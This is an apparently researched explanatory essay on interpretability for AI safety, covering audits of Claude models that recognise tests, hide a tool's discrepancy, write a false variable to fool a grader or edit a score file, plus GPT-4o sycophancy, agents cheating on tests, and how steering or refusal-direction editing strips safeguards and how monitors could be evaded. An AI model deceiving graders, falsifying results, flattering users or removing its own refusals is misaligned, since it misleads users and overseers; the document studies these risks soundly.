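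Anthropic points out that even the steered Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than Claude Sonnet 4. On the honeypots, the difference between 8 or 9 bad replies in 100 and 11 is too small to mean much. The sabotage test is stronger evidence, because Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time and the steered Sonnet 4.5 only a few per cent. A version of Sonnet 4.5 from partway through training reacted more strongly to the same steering, and on the honeypots it sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests was one of several reasons the model had learnt to behave better.

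### What else the steering might have changed

In the scenario about the students, the unsteered model refused to delete the files and didn't mention a test. When the auditors suppressed the direction that represents being tested rather than talking to a user, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. So the unsteered model may have recognised the test without saying so. But the steered model wrote no reasoning about the deletion, and unsteered models that misbehave in these scenarios usually do write some. The steered model may have taken every action on offer without considering the ethics, or the steering may have damaged its reasoning.

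The directions could also have captured something besides the recognition of tests. Anthropic thought they were unlikely to include a component for ethical behaviour, because the pairs of prompts don't mention right or wrong. General wariness seems more likely, at least for the feature for fake or suspicious content. A model that has become less suspicious might also go along with a bad instruction in real use, whether or not it thought it was being tested.

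Some of the longer audits fit this explanation. In 50 of them, another model set up a situation and talked to Sonnet 4.5 over several turns. With the suspicion feature suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 kept a mine at full production although the run-off was poisoning villagers. The added misbehaviour was passive compliance with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, and Anthropic saw no sign of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. In another case, though, the steered model can't have missed the problem, because it wrote that it was violating the policy while it trained a system on user data marked "Do Not Use".

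Steering also can't show how much these features affect the model's behaviour when nobody is steering it. To check this, the auditors used the features' activity to predict which of 1,000 replies from the earlier version of the model would be bad. Among replies that didn't mention a test, the predictions were only slightly better than chance. The features explain a small part of the variation in the model's behaviour, and someone monitoring them couldn't tell in advance when it would misbehave.

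A model that behaves better when it recognises a test may not be trying to deceive its testers. Anthropic points out that recognising a test could simply bring the model's ethical principles to mind. Similarly, a driver who sees a speed camera may slow down because it reminds her of the limit rather than to avoid a fine.

### A wrong tool and a right answer

The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions. The auditors had noticed that the model sometimes ignored the output of a software tool. In one test, described by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked it to run code to work out a sum whose answer is 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model's instructions required it to report results accurately and stated that the user couldn't see the tool's output. Opus 4.6 answered 491 and didn't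 mention that the tool had returned 492.

The transcript alone is compatible with a cover-up, a misreading or a preference for the model's own arithmetic. According to the descriptions, the model worked out 491 while reading the question and returned to that number when it answered. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy as it wrote but hadn't planned to deceive.

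They checked this account with an attribution graph, which doesn't rely on the autoencoder. The graph contained features for numbers ending in 91 on the original question, and the model attended more strongly to these than to the tool's result when it gave its answer. This is good evidence for the claim about where the number came from. The graph gives much less support to the claim about intent, because that claim depends on where the descriptions happened to mention deception, and such descriptions contain many false details.

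The case is also mild, because the user got the right answer and was misled only into thinking the tool had produced it. But in real work, the same behavior could hide a tool's faults from the people who rely on it.

The audit's best-corroborated result concerned language switching rather than deception. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the idea that the user was really Russian appeared repeatedly in the descriptions, well before the model wrote any Russian and before the prompt mentioned vodka. Changing the vodka to champagne made no difference. The auditors suspected faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the reply, then searched the data and found them. Auditors can rarely confirm a finding about deception this way, because there may be no equivalent record of what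 a model intended.

### A false statement for the grader

Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, produced something closer to deception during its training. In one task, it was told not to use macros (shortcuts that expand into longer code), but it used one anyway and set a variable in its script called "No_macro_used" to "True". Anyone who read the script could have seen that this was false, but not why the model wrote it, because its visible output contained no reasoning about the matter.

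In the descriptions of the model's activations, the variable was a trick to mislead a grader. If the descriptions are accurate, the model was trying, without being told to, to create a false belief so it would get a better score. This is deception by the definition used here, although the target was an imagined grader rather than a user.

The corroboration is indirect and comes from a different model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with hidden instructions that included a line of code rewarding even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward appeared in the descriptions. The researchers then edited the descriptions to replace the reward for even numbers with a penalty, and used this edit to steer the model at a single token, as in the test that changed "rabbit" to "mouse". The model gave odd numbers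 more often than after random steering of the same kind.

This is fairly strong evidence that the descriptions identified something the model used, because the edit changed only "reward" to "penalty" and did not mention odd numbers as the desired answer. However, the model's behaviour on this prompt was brittle, and a model that follows a stated reward is not necessarily misleading anyone. The claim that Mythos Preview meant to fool its grader still depends mainly on the descriptions.

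### Measuring suspicions that the model doesn't mention

Opus 4.6, like Sonnet 4.5, may recognize honeypots such as the blackmail scenario as tests. In one run, the model decided against blackmail without mentioning a test, while a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions for 50 random tokens in each reply. They counted a reply as test-aware if another model judged that at least one description showed awareness of being tested. The judging model agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

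The detector was first run on 50 real coding sessions inside Anthropic and flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing tests. On 10 of 16 sets of test questions, it flagged more than 5% of replies. In seven of those ten sets, the model never mentioned a test.

The percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. If a description wrongly suggested a test just once in 1,000 tokens, and such errors were independent, then the chance of at least one among 50 would be

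1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. Using 100 tokens would nearly double it. The rule can also miss things. In the blackmail scenario, it flagged fewer replies than openly mentioned a test, because the mention took up a small part of a very long reply and the random tokens usually missed it. The researchers therefore recommend using the measure only to compare one test or condition with another.

The model's actual beliefs can't be checked directly, so the researchers tested the measure by changing things that should affect the model's suspicion. Steering the model towards test awareness raised the measure on all six sets of questions they tried, and steering it away lowered the measure. This shows that steering and the measure pick up related information, but both work on the same activations and could share an error. As a more independent check, the researchers rewrote prompts to be more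 realistic. For example, they turned an exam question about an unknown chemical into a message from somebody who had just made it in a laboratory. Across 11 sets of questions, the more realistic versions scored the same or lower on the measure, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

The researchers prefer reading the model's activations to the simpler method of asking it afterwards whether it had been in a test. The question might prompt the model to connect clues that it hadn't connected while working, and a deceptive model could lie. The researchers acknowledge that a linear probe might work as well.

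The problem persists in later models. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour.

### Less flattery and more bluntness

The system cards say less about the inner workings of sycophancy, but the Sonnet 4.5 audit came across it by accident. The auditors wanted to exaggerate whatever training had changed in the model. For each possible next word, they took the score from the new model and the score from an older one, and added the difference back in:

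amplified score = new + α (new − old)

If a word scores 3 in the new model and 1 in the old one, then with α = 1 its amplified score is 5. The exaggerated model was quicker to point out that a scenario looked designed to pressure it, which the auditors were looking for. It was also blunter, and sometimes began with "Let me offer a reality check here" when a user got facts wrong. Anthropic thinks this came from training the model to flatter less, and that more such training could make a model rude.

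Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but its replies were slightly more often too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. This is what one would expect if training had moved the model along a broad scale from agreeable to critical, which seems to have happened on a small scale. These results measure what the models write and don't identify a component for sycophancy in either model.

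### Words that the model might say later

Natural language autoencoders produce whole paragraphs, and much of the content is invented. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which produces only single words. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the J-lens finds the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to write that word at some later point, not necessarily next.

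A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The researchers average these tables over many positions in text, which gives each layer one fixed conversion from activations to word scores. Suppose moving an activation one unit in some direction raises the later score for "fake" by 0.5 in one passage, 0.3 in another and 0.1 in a third. The average is 0.3, so an activation that extends four units in that direction adds 1.2 to the score. The J-lens therefore includes the average effect of the remaining layers, which the logit lens leaves out.

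The researchers call the collection of these patterns the J-space. At any moment it contains a few dozen concepts and accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, yet it can affect the answer. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers 8, and "spider" appears in the J-space although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with "ant", the answer became 6.

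They then returned to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the blackmail scenario. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space early in the prompt, before the model had written anything. "Leverage" and "blackmail" appeared as it read the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read about its shutdown. Sonnet 4.5 never blackmails anyone in this scenario, but it sometimes did when the researchers turned off the patterns for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario".

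This supports the earlier audit of the same model, and it used directions found in a different way, but it has the same weakness. "Fake" also appears in the J-space when Claude reads search results rigged to manipulate it, so the word isn't specific to being tested. Turning it off could make the model more gullible in general.

The clearest candidate for a case of hidden intent comes from the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. Somebody asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file that recorded the score. Reading the file would be enough to catch the falsification, but the J-lens adds some evidence that the model hadn't misunderstood the task. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false figures, and "realistic" over the sentence in which it decided to make the edit. Anthropic thinks "realistic" probably reflects an intention to make the figures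 look plausible. However, a single word is weak evidence of that intention, and "manipulation" could describe the act rather than be part of a plan.

The J-lens also worked on a model that researchers had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. Even on ordinary requests where the model's code looked unremarkable, the lens showed "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" at the start of its replies. It showed no such words for an unmodified model. As with other planted secrets, the training may have left an unusually clear trace.

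The J-space might help separate role-play from lying, which is a persistent problem in testing probes. When Claude plays a character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" appear in the J-space at the start of each turn. A false statement without those words would be more suspicious than one with them, though the researchers don't report testing this on labelled lies.

Another experiment suggests a serious gap in the method. Researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. Well-practised skills apparently don't go through the J-space. A lie that the model had to work out would probably leave words in the J-space, but a false answer that had become a habit might not. The method also covers only concepts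 that correspond to a single token, and nobody yet knows what determines which concepts enter the J-space.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated part of the work on an open-weight model, in a commentary that Anthropic had invited. In October 2026, Anthropic released preliminary results for an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters and mostly discards those that give poor readings. In Anthropic's tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the earlier version.

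The researchers also used the J-space to try to make a model more honest. They trained it only on what it would say if interrupted during a task and asked to reflect on its decisions, not on the task itself. Its rate of dishonest behaviour fell, and "honest" and "integrity" began to appear in the J-space during the tasks, which Anthropic takes as the explanation for the improvement. But the J-lens detects what a model is ready to say, so the words would also appear if the training had only made the model readier to talk about honesty, and the fall in dishonesty is therefore the more important result.

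### Why two laboratories changed direction

The Sonnet 4.5 audit impressed Google DeepMind's interpretability team, who made it the main example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. The team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now wanted to solve particular safety problems. In a talk that week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that the work on reverse-engineering whole networks had been useless for this audit, and that subtracting the difference between activations on a single pair of prompts had worked.

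That is a slight simplification, because ten of the 14 directions came from SAEs, and the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content was one of the two that caused several kinds of misbehaviour in the longer audits. The DeepMind post also describes Sonnet 4.5 as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic made. But the broader point holds, since researchers learned that the model's test results were misleading without having a complete account of the model.

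The team's other reason was its experience with SAEs in 2024. The researchers had spent months reducing the reconstruction error for a given number of active features, without knowing how low it needed to be or what they could do once they got there. They learnt far more when they tried to use SAEs for something. They now recommend proxy tasks, which are tasks with an objective measure of success, where success would persuade a sceptic that the research had moved closer to its real goal. They say researchers should try such a task after a while even in curiosity-driven projects, and Nanda aims for two weeks.

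A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that people can rarely foresee how a major discovery will be useful, and that Newton could hardly have planned his work around its likely effects within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. The DeepMind team don't rule out that full reverse-engineering could succeed with enough time, but they think it is still far off.

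Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models have begun attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

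Another reason to examine models' internals is that reading what they write may become less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These changes make internal methods more valuable but also harder to check, because a written plan to deceive is one of the few reliable labels of deception researchers have.

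Lindsey writes that Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are built on tools for translating a model's internal activity into text, but that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the company's main defence. This is a much smaller role than a switch for deception would have, and it is consistent with the audits, in which internal readings mostly supplied hypotheses that people then checked by other means.

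Other organisations also see a need for such monitors. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal of reward hacking, and probes that can detect the hacking as it happens. As an example of the problem, the company cites a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to find out how they could get away with cheating on a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is more cautious about monitoring of every kind. Its *Technical primer* (2026), published in December, warns that many of the techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful could get worse as AI develops.

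## How the same knowledge could serve misuse

A company that can find the parts of a model that go with deception and turn them down could also turn them up. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, warn that steering vectors can bring about harmful behaviour as easily as they suppress it. They class this kind of misuse as a current risk. The argument has three steps:

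1. A direction that lowers a behaviour when someone subtracts it may raise the behaviour when someone adds it.
2. A map of a model's safeguards shows which parts to weaken.
3. Publishing the map may therefore help people who want a model to deceive, flatter or conceal more, or to stop refusing.

How much this knowledge helps someone misuse a model depends on what they can do to it and whether a prompt or some retraining would work just as well.

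### The scam email that Claude refused to write

In the usual example, from 2024, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to write an email requesting that someone send the user money. The model refused, on the grounds that this would be unethical and possibly illegal without a legitimate reason. When they increased the activation of its feature for scam emails, it wrote an "Urgent Request for Funds" that asked the recipient to transfer $1,000,000 immediately and promised to repay it with interest.

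Hardly anybody would fall for this email, and the request may have been innocent, since people do ask relatives for money. The experiment shows that a change inside a model can override a refusal it learnt in training, but not that the change made the model better at fraud. The researchers also published only one email and didn't report what happened when they lowered the feature. So the example is evidence that adding a direction can do harm, but not that subtracting it would prevent harm.

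Adding a feature and subtracting it often don't have opposite effects on a model's behaviour. They did for the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. But turning down features labelled for deception didn't stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying in the party game, and disclaimers became rarer whether the researchers raised or lowered the self-disclaimer feature.

This asymmetry somewhat favours misuse. A developer who wants an honest model has to find whatever the model's own lies depend on, deal with any backup components and leave everything else intact for millions of users. Someone who wants a dishonest model needs only one direction that produces lies, and can discard garbled replies. Most of the published demonstrations with deception and secrecy features have increased those behaviours, so for now the features may be more useful for making a model deceive than for stopping it. But making a model deceive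 was already easy, since a prompt alone was enough to get all 38 models in the party game to lie.

### Removing refusals with and without a map

There is better evidence that mapping a model's internals can expose a safeguard. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that refusal in many open-weight models depended largely on one direction. This finding is useful to developers who want a stronger safeguard and to anyone who wants to remove the existing one.

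*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* later found different directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear. Some components of refusal also remained after the researchers removed a direction, much as backup components can keep a behaviour going after an edit. A single direction therefore doesn't fully account for refusal, but knowing one may be enough for an attacker.

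The same edit can make a model both more honest and easier to misuse. Claude 3.5 Haiku had been giving false answers, without warning, to users who had stated a harmful intent. When Anthropic's researchers turned down a refusal feature, the model went back to giving those users correct answers.

An attacker may not need to know which internal directions control a model's behaviour. *The Rogue Scalpel*, a 2025 paper in the programme of the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, reports that steering a model in a random direction can raise its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%, and that steering with harmless-looking SAE features has a comparable effect.

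Changing a model's internals is therefore risky for developers even when they have good intentions. A company that steers its chatbot to flatter less could, without noticing, make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. That is a more serious side effect than most that researchers have found with persona vectors. A failure rate of 1% is also high for a product that receives harmful requests every day.

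If a random push can weaken a safeguard, keeping the map secret protects less than it seems to. Secrecy still helps, because a random push leaves most refusals in place, while removing the refusal direction disabled most of them in the models in the 2024 paper. The two papers used different models and tests, so the comparison is rough, but a good map evidently helps a great deal in stopping a model from refusing.

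### Who could act on a map

Knowing where a model's internal switches are is of little use to someone who can't access them. Reading activations doesn't change the output, so it can't by itself make a model lie. Changing activations requires control over the model while it runs, and making a permanent change requires control over the weights.

| Who | Can read activations | Can change them | What a published map adds |
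|---|---|---|---|
| User of a closed chatbot | No | No | Perhaps some hints for wording prompts |
| Customer offered feature controls | As far as the provider allows | As far as the provider allows | Ideas about which controls to try |
| User of an open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Less work to find a direction |
| Thief of a closed model's weights | Yes | Yes | The same, if the map fits the stolen model |
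| Developer | Yes | Yes, for every user | Little, since it can make its own |
| Government | With its own model or a developer's help | With its own model or a developer's help | Little, if a developer cooperates |

A company could also read its model's internal features to look for what the model has inferred about a user, such as the user's gender, even if the model never mentions it. Barez and colleagues point out that attackers who know which features a monitor checks may be able to write requests that leave those features inactive.

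Claude's users could not have run the scam-email experiment because they could only send text. They may get indirect help from open-weight models, whose internals they can inspect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may be able to use these models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, where the provider's controls and monitoring make weaknesses harder to find. But a feature dictionary is specific to the model it came from, so a published feature can at most give these users an idea to try in a prompt. Cleverly phrased prompts already get past the safeguards of closed chatbots without this help.

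Customers with feature controls are somewhere in between. Goodfire offered these controls through a service called Ember, and McGrath's *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* describes its precautions. The company removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour from Ember, and filtered the model's inputs and outputs. Safety researchers could apply to use the removed features.

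The filters on inputs and outputs were probably a more important precaution than removing features by their labels, which works only if the labels describe what the features do, and many don't. The results with random directions also suggest that customers could accidentally weaken a model's refusals by using a feature that looks harmless.

Someone who stole a closed model's weights would have as much control as the user of an open-weight model, but over a more capable system. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. The theft would be by far the hardest part. A published map of the same model would then save some work, but without one the thief could still retrain the model or look for directions by known methods.

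*Misuse of interpretability techniques*, an entry in the AI risk catalogue PromptRiskDB, lists censorship among the possible abuses. But a government that wants a model to withhold information from the public doesn't need interpretability if it can give orders to the developer. Some models developed in China already give false answers to politically sensitive questions, which they presumably learnt to do in training.

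### Thousands of altered models

Users of open-weight models are the only group that has clearly acted on this kind of knowledge. WYSU reports that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models whose refusals people had removed by editing the weights, up from about 600 in 2024. The editing used to require a senior specialist, but anyone with an ordinary laptop can now do it.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives a more detailed count, which includes models altered by retraining. People published 3,471 original models without safeguards on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies that are easier to run at home. About 89 new originals appeared each month until somebody automated the editing in late 2025, and an average of about 338 appeared each month over the next four and a half months. Taking down an original doesn't remove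 the copies, because other people repackage the models under separate accounts.

CTC West Point, a terrorism research centre, published results from a benchmark of how AI models respond to terrorist misuse. The results showed almost no guardrails in open-weight models altered in this way.

It is much harder to establish how much harm has followed. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications built to work with models of this type and classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, such as those designed for fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve good or bad purposes. New applications began to appear faster in mid-2025, several months before the surge in altered models, and the researchers think this had more to do with how easy the models had become to install. The number of altered models is therefore a poor measure of misuse.

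Outsiders can see little of what people do with the models on their own computers. WYSU mentions a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used one to research explosives, and a forum user who wanted help with scam calls. It also mentions legitimate uses, such as computer security research and attack simulations by law enforcement. One researcher was struck by how cheerfully some altered models called a plan to build a bomb a great idea. If editing removes a model's refusals but leaves its sycophancy, a user with a violent plan gets encouragement as well as information.

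People were removing safeguards from language models before anyone published the refusal direction. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of the use of these altered models in cybercrime, traces the techniques for making them back to the first large language models, and the older techniques rely on retraining. But according to research that WYSU cites, models with edited weights now outnumber those altered by other methods. Knowledge of the refusal direction evidently made an existing form of misuse cheaper and easier. This is the best real-world support for the misuse argument, but it concerns refusal, and nothing comparable has happened with features for deception, flattery or secrecy.

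### Flattery that kept users coming back

A chatbot company might want its model to flatter users more because flattery keeps them using the product. The nearest documented case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that OpenAI had tested several versions on some of its users. Those users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user.

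Users complained at once, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it hadn't intended the change. It had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy.

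OpenAI released a more flattering model after learning that it brought people back, even though some of its staff had objected. Commercial pressure can evidently push a company toward flattery without anyone deciding on it. The release isn't evidence that OpenAI set out to make the model flatter people, and the model's quick withdrawal is evidence against that. The version OpenAI went back to was also somewhat flattering, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic.

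Both accounts attribute the flattery to training, and neither mentions steering or any internal feature. OpenAI then reduced it within days by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. A company could use the same methods to increase flattery.

Feature controls would mainly let a chatbot company adjust flattery more finely. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, a 2024 post promoting the company's tools, gives the example of a customer-service agent that offers bigger discounts when the model detects that the customer is angry. A chatbot company could similarly increase the praise for users who seem about to leave. The public noticed HH's flattery quickly because it was absurd. HH called a proposed "soggy cereal cafe" a promising business idea, for example. Milder flattery, directed at only some users, might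 have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Instructions and safeguards that users can't see

A business that builds a product on someone else's model may want the model to hide its instructions. It can tell the model to keep them confidential or to deny having any. The evidence that steering can also do this comes from laboratory experiments. Raising a secrecy feature made Claude 3 Sonnet plan to lie to a user. In the hidden-key experiment, however, raising the relevant features did not reliably keep the key secret, so a business would do better to use instructions. Public evidence of a business using steering this way would be hard to find, because a customer who sees only the text can't tell a steered model from one with secret instructions.

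Anthropic came close to providing a real case of concealment through steering. In the system card for its model Claude Fable 5, published on 9 June 2026, the company said it would limit the model's help with developing advanced language models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the card as saying that these limits would "not be visible to the user" and would work through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" (a light form of retraining). Anthropic's reason was that using Claude to develop competing models broke its terms of service.

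When a request triggered Fable 5's safeguards for biology or computer security, the user saw a notice and got a less powerful model. Under the new limits, Fortune (2026) explained, a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what people ask or tell them that it won't.

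By 11 June Anthropic had reversed the policy, as Dent reported in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (2026). The revised card describes a safeguard that instead switches to one of Anthropic's Opus models, as Fable 5's other safeguards do.

Anthropic had announced the plan in a public document, which a company intent on deceiving people would be unlikely to do. But a user who received a weakened answer would still have thought it was the model's best effort, and deliberately creating that false belief is deception by the definition used here. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* adds that the plan plausibly conflicted with Claude's published constitution, under which the model should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. A company's promise about how it trained its model gives less assurance if the company can quietly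 change the model's behaviour while the model is running.

The card listed steering vectors as one of three possible methods, so the episode doesn't prove that Anthropic steered anyone's conversation. It does suggest that the company thought prompts or retraining could achieve the same result. The plan was objectionable because the company decided not to tell users, and that decision required no knowledge of the model's features.

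### What a map adds to prompting and retraining

A method of misuse can matter without making anything new possible, if it takes fewer resources, is more precise or is harder to detect. The strongest reply to the misuse argument is that people can already get the same behavior by other means. Prompts make models lie, user ratings made GPT-4o flatter people, and retraining removes refusals. This reply is largely right for someone who wants a deceptive or flattering chatbot today, but it doesn't address those possible advantages.

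How much effort a published feature dictionary would save depends on what the person wants to do. Making a large dictionary takes a lot of resources, but Templeton and colleagues note that this work is done only once, and that finding a feature afterwards usually takes only a few well-chosen prompts. If a developer published the dictionary for an open-weight model, everyone else could skip the work of making it. For a single known trait, though, building a direction from labelled examples takes so little effort that the dictionary saves little. Published features would be most useful to somebody who wanted to alter many behaviours or find weaknesses that nobody had described.

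Claims that feature steering is more precise than prompting deserve some scepticism. Goodfire said that feature steering could replace months of retraining and let users set a trait to any strength, whereas with a prompt they could only ask for more or less of it. It has since withdrawn its feature interface. In independent tests, plain prompts usually beat feature steering, and steering one trait typically changed a few dozen others. These side effects may not matter to someone running a crude scam, but they would matter a great deal to a company that wanted to mislead its customers quietly, because odd replies attract attention.

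Steering's more serious advantage for misuse is concealment. A model can sometimes reveal a secret prompt by repeating it, but a steering vector contains no text to repeat. Retraining leaves no prompt behind either, but auditors could often get test models to reveal secrets trained into them by writing the start of the model's reply.

In their survey, Barez and colleagues see a similar danger in knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights so that it answers a particular factual question differently. Early methods substantially damaged the model's other abilities, but newer ones do much less damage. The researchers warn that as editing becomes more precise, harmful edits become more likely to go undetected.

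An edit of this kind could also defeat a lie detector. Suppose someone alters a model so that it consistently gives the wrong safe dose for a medicine. If the edit has changed what the model treats as true, the model is mistaken rather than lying, so the detector probably won't flag the answer, even though the person who made the edit is deceiving the patient. An auditor with the original weights could compare the two versions and look for the change, but a patient using a closed chatbot can't see either version.

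## Whether to publish the maps and who should have access

Somebody outside the company would need the model's weights to check for an edit like that, and anyone with the weights can also edit the model. Interpretability researchers have argued since at least 2022 about how much of their work to make public. They have mostly worried that a better understanding of models will help companies build more powerful ones before anyone knows how to make them safe. Precautions against that danger don't necessarily prevent the misuse of a deception feature, and some of them make that misuse easier.

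### The case that defenders gain more

In *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* (2022), the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn borrows from biosecurity the idea that some research, such as work on walls, mostly helps defenders, while other research, such as making viruses more dangerous, mostly helps attackers. A laboratory that creates a deadly virus to develop a vaccine has added a threat even if the vaccine never works. Developing a vaccine against a whole family of viruses is safer because it doesn't require creating a new threat.

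Hobbhahn thinks many kinds of interpretability research are more like the broad vaccine, for six reasons:

1. People can act on what a tool reveals straight away, for example by switching off a dangerous model. Turning the same insight into a more capable model takes further work.
2. The tools work on small models, so nobody has to build a more powerful one to develop them.
3. Developers can use the tools during training, before they release a model.
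4. Methods carry over from one kind of network to another. The idea of circuits, for instance, came from research on image models.
5. If researchers could automate the tools, developers could apply them quickly to each new model. Hobbhahn is unsure that this will be realistic soon.
6. Making a model safe probably requires a detailed understanding of it, whereas developers can make it more capable by trial and error.

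The attackers in this argument are mainly developers who want more capable models. Most of the six reasons stop favouring the defender if the attacker instead wants to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. Subtracting a published refusal direction takes almost no further work, but a developer has to retrain the model to repair the safeguard and can't recall copies already downloaded. Tools that work on small models and carry over to new ones are just as convenient for the attacker. Quick deployment doesn't help the defender much, because a developer can't run a monitor on a stranger's computer. One explainer for policymakers describes this problem in its title, *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*.

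The sixth reason still partly holds. Attackers don't need interpretability, since they can also remove refusals by retraining. But altered models became far more common after somebody automated the editing, so a method can do a lot of harm even when attackers have other ways to get the same result.

Published maps seem to favor whoever controls the running model. With a closed model this is the developer, and outsiders can do little with the map. Anyone who runs a copy of an open-weight model controls that copy. A company that runs one for its customers can monitor it with a published probe, but a fraudster will leave the probe out.

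Hobbhahn accepts that some interpretability research, such as a close study of one phenomenon, may give defenders almost no advantage. The post's example is Neel Nanda's analysis of grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly learns the general rule. If developers understood grokking, they might be able to train models faster. Nanda replied that the work was on toy models far from the state of the art, and that any effect on capabilities would be too indirect to predict. Hobbhahn agreed that publishing the analysis had been right.

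Another reader warned that future models will probably train on the whole internet, including descriptions of any tool that researchers publish. A model might then be able to predict what its examiners expect to see. But to fool a probe, it would also have to control its own activations, which is presumably much harder than recognising a test.

### The worry about capabilities

*The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023), which Elliot Mckernon wrote for the organisation Convergence Analysis from Justin Shovelain's ideas, argues for more caution because the better people understand a model, the easier it is to improve. Mckernon's first example is Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained after working out how a model's size should grow with the available computing power. Chinchilla outperformed its competitors, but it is a doubtful example because DeepMind found the rule by training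 many models and comparing them, without looking inside any of them. Hobbhahn treats such scaling laws as a case where developers can build better models without really understanding why they are better.

Mckernon's other example is stronger. Anthropic's research on induction heads was a core motivation for two papers on making models more capable, as their authors confirmed. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. One result was H3, a design from December 2022 meant to replace attention with a method that needed less computation but could still do this kind of recall, so that models could handle longer texts.

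More recent signs also suggest that interpretability can improve models. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits sustained study of attention with many fundamental improvements, though it counts informal analysis as interpretability. Goodfire now wants to use interpretability to steer training, which it calls intentional design. A company that could choose what a model learns might make the model more honest, or better at whatever customers pay for. It is hard to say how much interpretability has sped up AI development so far, but it would be unwise to assume that it can't.

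To reduce the risk, Mckernon suggests studying a model's values rather than its plans, because a model could use what people learn about its planning to plan better. Mckernon also suggests making models understandable to humans rather than to AI, because a model that understood its own workings might improve itself very quickly. Researchers no longer follow the second suggestion. Language models now label features and run audits, and some are trained specifically to read activations.

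Worries about capabilities and worries about misuse can lead to opposite advice. Some people who worry about capabilities think it is riskier to publish a clearer picture of how a model works than a way to steer it, because steering at least gives people more control. Someone who worries about misuse should be more concerned about the steering method, because an attacker can use a ready-made direction immediately.

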